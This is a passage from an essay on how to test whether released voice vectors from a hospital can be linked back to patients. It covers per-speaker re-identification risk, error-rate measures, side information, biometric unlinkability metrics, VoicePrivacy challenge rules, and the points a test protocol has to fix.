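None of the 58 learned-matching curves came from voices. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* uses 29 known speakers for its main English test and 18 for French. Both galleries are too small to show whether a disguised voice will behave more like a face or a writing style.

### The spread between people

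An average match rate of 50% could mean that every patient faces even odds, or that the attacker always finds half the patients and never finds the rest. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* found a pattern much closer to the second. The researchers attacked disguised recordings of 4,949 speakers, testing all 18 combinations of three attacker designs, two disguising systems and one, three or five utterances per speaker. They trained each attacker on the output of the system it attacked, which they treat as a worst case. For each combination, they tried to match every speaker 55 times, in galleries of 21 to 22,024 people.

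With one utterance, most speakers had a match rate close to 0. With five, most had a rate of 1, meaning that the attacker found them in all 55 attempts.

The hospital can't rely on removing the people at risk from the file, because they aren't always the same people. Only 5 speakers were among the easiest to match in all 18 combinations, while 4,300 were among the easiest in at least one. Changing only the attacker's design, the disguise or the amount of speech replaced much of the list of easiest speakers. On average, two lists that differed in one of these ways shared between about 29% and 47% of their combined members.

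The study rightly concludes that risk doesn't depend on the speaker alone, but some people do seem to be easier targets. Appearing in all 18 lists is a very strict requirement. Two lists that each held a random quarter of the speakers would share only about 14% of their combined members, though tied scores probably made some of the real lists larger, which would raise that figure. Either way, a hospital can't establish that a patient is safe from re-identification by testing one attacker.

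The EER also hides how well an attack works at other thresholds, which the attacker is free to choose. Suppose that, at a very strict threshold, an attack finds only 5% of patients but wrongly accepts just 1 in 100,000 of the other people. If the attacker searched 1,000 names for each patient, about 83% of the reported matches would be correct. Another attack with the same EER might have no threshold that works this well. For this reason, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) argue in *VoxGuard* for testing at low false-match rates. They found that some attacks were orders of magnitude stronger at those rates than others with a similar EER.

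Under the European rule that a file must protect everyone in it, a file fails if an attacker can confidently identify even 5% of the patients.

### What else the attacker knows

Return to the gallery of 1,000, where about 200 wrong people remained at an EER of 20%. Suppose the file also lists each patient's sex and age band, and one person in 20 shares any given combination. Now about 10 wrong people remain. Here is the same calculation for a stronger attacker too:

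| What the attacker uses | Wrong people remaining | Chance of naming the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age band only | 50 | 2% |
| Vector only, EER 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| Vector with EER 20%, plus sex and age band | 10 | 8% |
| Vector only, EER 2% | 20 | 5% |
| Vector with EER 2%, plus sex and age band | 1 | 62% |

A weakly leaking vector thus acts as one more quasi-identifier. At an equal error rate (EER) of 20%, it narrows the pool of candidates about as much as a column with five equally common values would, except that it excludes the right person a fifth of the time. A publisher who would hesitate to add a column for region should also hesitate to release this vector.

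The calculation assumes that the vector's errors are unrelated to sex or age. This is not true of real voices, because people of the same sex and a similar age tend to sound alike. If all 200 wrong matches were of the patient's sex, knowing the sex would exclude nobody, and an age band shared by one person in ten would leave 20 wrong people instead of 10. The table therefore probably overstates how far the two clues together narrow the matches. A clue unrelated to the voice, such as the date of a hospital visit, would come closer to its calculated effect.

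Counting in bits shows why the last row is so much worse than the others. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and sex and age band provide 4.3 bits. At an EER of 20%, the right person is four times as likely to pass the threshold as a wrong one, which adds 2 bits. At an EER of 2%, the right person is 49 times as likely to pass, which adds 5.6 bits and brings the total with sex and age band to 9.9.

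*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Vali and colleagues, 2025) measures leaks without a threshold. The method ranks everyone in the gallery by similarity and records the right person's position. If the right person ranks k-th with probability p in a gallery of N people, that rank reveals log₂(N × p) bits. Among 11,696 speakers, voice pitch alone ranked the right one first 0.38% of the time, which is 44 times the rate expected by chance. Pitch leaked about 1 bit on average and 5.5 at most. Leaks from independent features add up, so an attacker can learn more by combining several features that are each nearly useless alone.

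Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) found in *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* that leading voice disguises with an equal error rate (EER) of 48%, close to the ideal 50%, could still leak 1 bit from a single utterance in the worst case. One bit doubles the attacker's chance of success. That hardly helps someone searching a whole city, but it helps a lot if other clues have already narrowed the search to three people.

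Researchers have started to build clues such as location into their tests. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) restricts the search to people whose location fits the target's, and also covers the more realistic case in which the attacker knows only some people's locations.

### How biometrics already does it

Makers of fingerprint and face login systems have long had to judge stored representations of people. These systems store a template, a list of values computed from the customer's finger or face, and compare it with a new scan at each login. A thief who steals templates from a bank and a gym could try to work out which customers they have in common. The standard ISO/IEC 24745 therefore requires that nobody can reconstruct the original sample from a protected template, and that templates "should not be linkable across applications or databases".

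The standard's requirement came without an agreed way to measure it. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, whose method first appeared several years earlier, propose one. The tester makes at least six databases from the same people, protecting each with a different secret key, then compares templates across them. This gives one set of similarity scores for same-person pairs and another for different-person pairs. For any score s, the measure is

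D(s) = P(same person | s) − P(different people | s)

with negative values counted as zero. Averaging D over the same-person pairs gives a figure for the whole system, which is 0 if the two sets of scores look identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

The probabilities depend on how common same-person pairs are. Suppose a score is four times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, a pair with that score has an 80% chance of coming from one person, and D is 0.6. In a search of 1,000 people, only 1 comparison in 1,000 is a same-person pair, so the chance is 0.4% and D is 0. When the true proportion is unknown, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues assume equal numbers, which they regard as the worst case. This assumption makes systems easy to compare, but it is a poor guide to any particular search.

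Speech researchers borrowed both the requirement and the measure. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) cites the standard and tests voice disguises with linkage attacks, and *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment* (2021) calculates D for individual speakers. The per-speaker study of 4,949 people also reports "linkability", but defines it as the share of searches that rank the right person first, so a score of 0.5 there does not mean the same as a D of 0.5. Vauquier and colleagues derived this definition from European regulators' 2014 guidance on anonymisation, and the French data protection authority validated their framework.

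Biometrics shows that linkage can serve as a routine test for stored vectors, but the field hasn't set a pass mark. Its researchers also usually study whether one company's templates can be matched to another's, which is a narrower question than whether anyone can match a patient to a podcast appearance.

### Is a score that moves still a benchmark?

One could object that if the result depends on the attacker, the gallery and the side information, two hospitals could test the same vectors and reach opposite conclusions, so linkage is no benchmark at all. In *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026) accept that the result depends on the test conditions. They write that a measured score is a snapshot of one method, one attacker and one dataset, and warn against comparing scores across studies.

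Testers can fix and publish the conditions that a re-identification score depends on, as the VoicePrivacy contests do. In 2026, every team faces the same recordings, the same list of 41,804 main English test pairs and the same attacker design, retrained on that team's own output. The organisers set minimum equal error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and rank the systems that reach each level by how well they preserve words and emotions. Results on the rival tests also depend on the test conditions. A trained adversary's accuracy depends on the adversary and on how many people it has to tell apart, and even the differential privacy limit on correct guesses changes with the number of people.

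I find this reply convincing as far as comparing systems goes.

Re-identification attacks are less useful for declaring a file safe than for ranking systems. The contest's four levels are categories for ranking, and an EER of 40% does not establish that a file is anonymous. A fixed attacker also becomes outdated, as happened in the Attacker Challenge when outsiders built attackers that beat the official one.

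Fixed test conditions can also be wrong. *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation* (2025) found a case in which a flawed test overstated protection by 74%, enough to turn an EER of 23% into 40%. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) compared two contest entries with almost the same EER, about 41%. Among 40 people, an attacker ranked the right speaker first 5% of the time against the first entry and 69% against the second. They suspect that the second system had left the known speakers' recordings effectively undisguised. If so, the official attacker was comparing disguised speech with ordinary speech, and failed for reasons unrelated to privacy.

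The test recordings can also make a system score too low, because an attacker can recognise some audiobook readers by their books. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) converted the recordings to text and back into speech, and an attacker using only the sequence of speech sounds still reached an EER of 32.3%. A system that preserves the words therefore can't be expected to reach the 40% level against that attacker on those recordings.

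### What the protocol must specify

For the hospital's file, a usable protocol would have to settle these points before anyone runs the attack:

1. What the release contains, including the number of vectors per patient, the amount of speech behind each one and the other columns. *VoxTubeS* (2026) found that attacks on disguised speech grew stronger as the attacker pooled more utterances per speaker.
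2. Which encoders the attacker has, what the attacker may train on, and how many attacker designs the tester will try. The attacker must be free to process the gallery in whatever way works best.
3. How many outside recordings of each patient the attacker gets, how old they are and how they were made. They must not be the recordings behind the released vectors.
4. Who is in the gallery. The tester should report several sizes, up to the largest realistic one, and state what share of the patients the gallery contains.
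5. Which other facts the attacker knows, and about how many people.
6. What counts as success. Khvatov and Neyman (2026), in *CVPL*, separate a plausible link from a correct one, and in their simulated customer data an established matching method linked 93% of records but was right about only 13% of its links.
7. How to report results for individual patients, including the worst-protected ones, alongside the average.
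8. The pass mark, and the date of the next test.

The tester should also publish the raw similarity scores. Šterns and colleagues point out that others can then apply new measures to old tests without needing the recordings, which they should never have if the people recorded are patients.

The pass mark is a decision about acceptable risk, and no protocol can calculate it. The lower the attack success rate it allows, the more patients the test needs. If an attacker fails to find any of 29 patients, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need to test about 3,000 patients with no successful matches.
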